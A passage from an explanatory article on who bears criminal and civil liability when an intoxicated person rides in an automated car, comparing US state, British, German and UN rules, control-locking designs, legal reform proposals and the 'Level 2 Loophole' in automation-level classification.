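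Florida's offence is broader. It covers anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, which the standard jury instruction defines as being in the vehicle and having the capability to operate it, whether or not the person is doing so. A separate Florida statute treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, "unless the context otherwise requires". A court would have to decide whether a drunk-driving case is such a context. An owner could be at risk without touching the controls if they are unlocked. Locked controls would let the owner's lawyer argue that the owner lacked the capability to operate the car, unless the owner could have unlocked them from the touchscreen.

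British law also punishes being "in charge" of a car while over the limit, but the accused has a defence if there was no likelihood of their driving while still over the limit. A lock that lasts until the owner is sober would be strong evidence for that defence, and one that opens when the car parks would be weaker because the owner could then drive away.

In Germany, the drunk-driving offence requires a person to actually drive, so a failed attempt to steer should not be enough. But a private owner there can use an autonomous mode only in an approved area and with a technical supervisor. If the car has only a conditional system, the owner is the driver from the start, so a drunk owner commits the offence by setting off, whether or not they later try to steer.

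The UN's readiness test would not reliably protect this owner. Someone who grabs the wheel and stares at an imagined dog shows both signs described above, touching the controls and looking at the road. The October proposal would help because it would also require an appropriate response, and a sharp swerve on an empty road is a poor response. A breath sensor or a camera trained to recognise drunkenness would address the problem more directly.

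Compensating the cyclist is separate from punishing the owner. In Britain, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible. In Germany, the car's registered keeper is liable for injuries it causes without proof of fault. So the owner in this example would also have to answer for a crash in the locked car, normally through insurance, even as a blameless passenger.

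All of these rules depend on knowing who was steering. The UN rules require automated vehicles to record when a feature is activated and deactivated, and to make that information available on the car's display (GlobalAutoRegs). A useful record for this case would also show the force on the wheel and whether the car responded to it. Without that, the owner of the second car could claim that the automation had caused the swerve.

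### Lock the controls or change the law?

Widen and Wolf (2025), in *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, argue that engineers should treat this legal exposure as a design problem. A person convicted of manslaughter, or held liable for more than their insurance covers, suffers serious harm, and a manufacturer can prevent some of that harm before building the car. Widen and Wolf propose that lawyers, engineers, marketers and managers together write specifications for a car that is fit to carry intoxicated people in any US state.

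If the law can hold someone responsible for a car merely because they are able to control it, then every working control is a legal risk to a drunk occupant, even if they never use it. Locking the wheel and pedals for the whole trip removes the most obvious means of control, but the designer still has to examine the others, including the touchscreen, the gear selector and the button that ends the ride.

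Widen told Gazetteer SF that a panic button, or Waymo's option to end a ride early, gives a passenger "a certain amount of control" (*Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks*). The liability risk comes from the button's presence, so passengers cannot avoid it by not pressing the button.

Removing the stop button would be a mistake because passengers need it in an emergency, but this reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would require it. Pressing the button is hardly driving, since the car still does the steering and braking. A passenger who tells a human taxi driver to pull over has about as much control, and nobody prosecutes them for drunk driving. The concern about unlocked steering is much stronger. However, Widen's point is that the law is uncertain, and a passenger with the better argument could still face a manslaughter charge.

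The alternative is to change the law, which Widen and Wolf also recommend. Their model is the Graves Amendment, a federal law that protects car rental companies from liability for crashes their customers cause. Similar amendments would protect owners and occupants of highly automated vehicles from liability based only on owning the vehicle or being able to control it. Koopman goes further in the same article: "The drunk person should have no culpability at all." He and Widen would both hold the company responsible unless the passenger had behaved recklessly or negligently.

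The industry is less convinced that new law is needed. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it would bear the liability the law imposes on it and that passengers would not be responsible for injuries its vehicles caused. This is reassuring about compensation, but a company cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring charges. AVIA, the industry's lobby group, wants automated vehicles to fit into "the liability regimes in place today", but those regimes are the source of the uncertainty. Widen said that no bill so far had been any good.

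Legal reform is the better answer for robotaxi passengers, because they can't choose which buttons the car has. For owners of dual-mode cars, a lock is worth having even if the law changes, because it prevents the swerve as well as the prosecution, and legal protection alone would not protect the cyclist.

California would need to amend section 38750 before owners could rely on such a lock. The amendment could let a person give up the steering wheel and pedals before a trip, provided that they can still order the car to stop. The law would then protect a decision made while sober from being reversed after drinking.

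### Avoiding the rules by naming a supervisor

Most of these laws apply only to vehicles at Level 3 and above. Because a level describes what the manufacturer intends, a company can avoid these laws by declaring that a human supervises the car. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 Loophole". A state may require a permit for a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver but not for a Level 2 car with a supervisor, even though the two can look identical from the outside.

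Koopman describes a robotaxi with no controls inside and a remote employee who watches ten such cars at once. The company could call that employee the supervisor and classify the system as Level 2. Drivers behind the wheel often failed to step in during the Swedish experiment, and someone watching ten video feeds would probably do worse.

Level 2 cars are subject to some rules. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was active within 30 seconds of impact, so a crash can still be reportable if the system switched off just before it. In 2026 the agency sought to renew these requirements with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies (NHTSA (2026)). NHTSA can also order a recall of a defective system at any level. But reports and recalls follow crashes, whereas a state that requires a permit can question a company before its cars arrive.

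In countries that use UN rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) requires supervised systems to pass their own approval process, so a car labelled Level 2 is still regulated, but under different rules. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), ETSC objected to amendments that give these systems more freedom, because the car takes on more of the driving while the driver remains fully responsible. In Britain, the 2024 Act also makes it an offence for a company to promote a car in a way likely to make people believe it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to.

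A manufacturer's label for a car's automation level also does not bind a criminal court, as Widen and Koopman point out in *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, a 2023 JURIST commentary. Uber called its Tempe car Level 4, and a Tesla in a fatal California crash had a Level 2 system, but prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel in both cases. The Uber operator pleaded guilty to a felony, and the Tesla driver pleaded no contest. A court could also hold the user of a Level 3 car criminally responsible for a crash that happened while they were reading, even if the manufacturer had said they could read. It might do the same for a crash three seconds after a takeover request, since no American state had adopted the ten-second allowance in the UN rules.

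This independence does little to close the loophole, because the courts hold the company's designated supervisor responsible. It may even make the loophole more attractive, since the label lets the company avoid regulatory oversight while the supervisor takes the blame.

Koopman proposes classifying vehicles by what they can do. Regulators would treat any car with a remote connection that can control its motion, directly or indirectly, as an autonomous vehicle, whatever level the manufacturer claims. A vehicle marketed as a robotaxi, with no driver or controls inside, would count as a robotaxi even if a remote operator could steer it.

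The second half of the proposal is easy to accept. The first half is too broad, because it could cover an ordinary car that its owner moves out of a tight parking space with a phone. A speed limit or an exception for owners within sight of the car would fix that. The first half also fails to cover a supervised car with a driver in the seat and no remote control, whose software is good enough that the driver has stopped watching. California's statute defines autonomous technology by its capability to drive without active control or monitoring by a person, which could cover such a car. The DMV has accepted that Tesla's supervised system falls outside the definition because the system still needs a driver, although the DMV told the company in 2022 that it was reconsidering.
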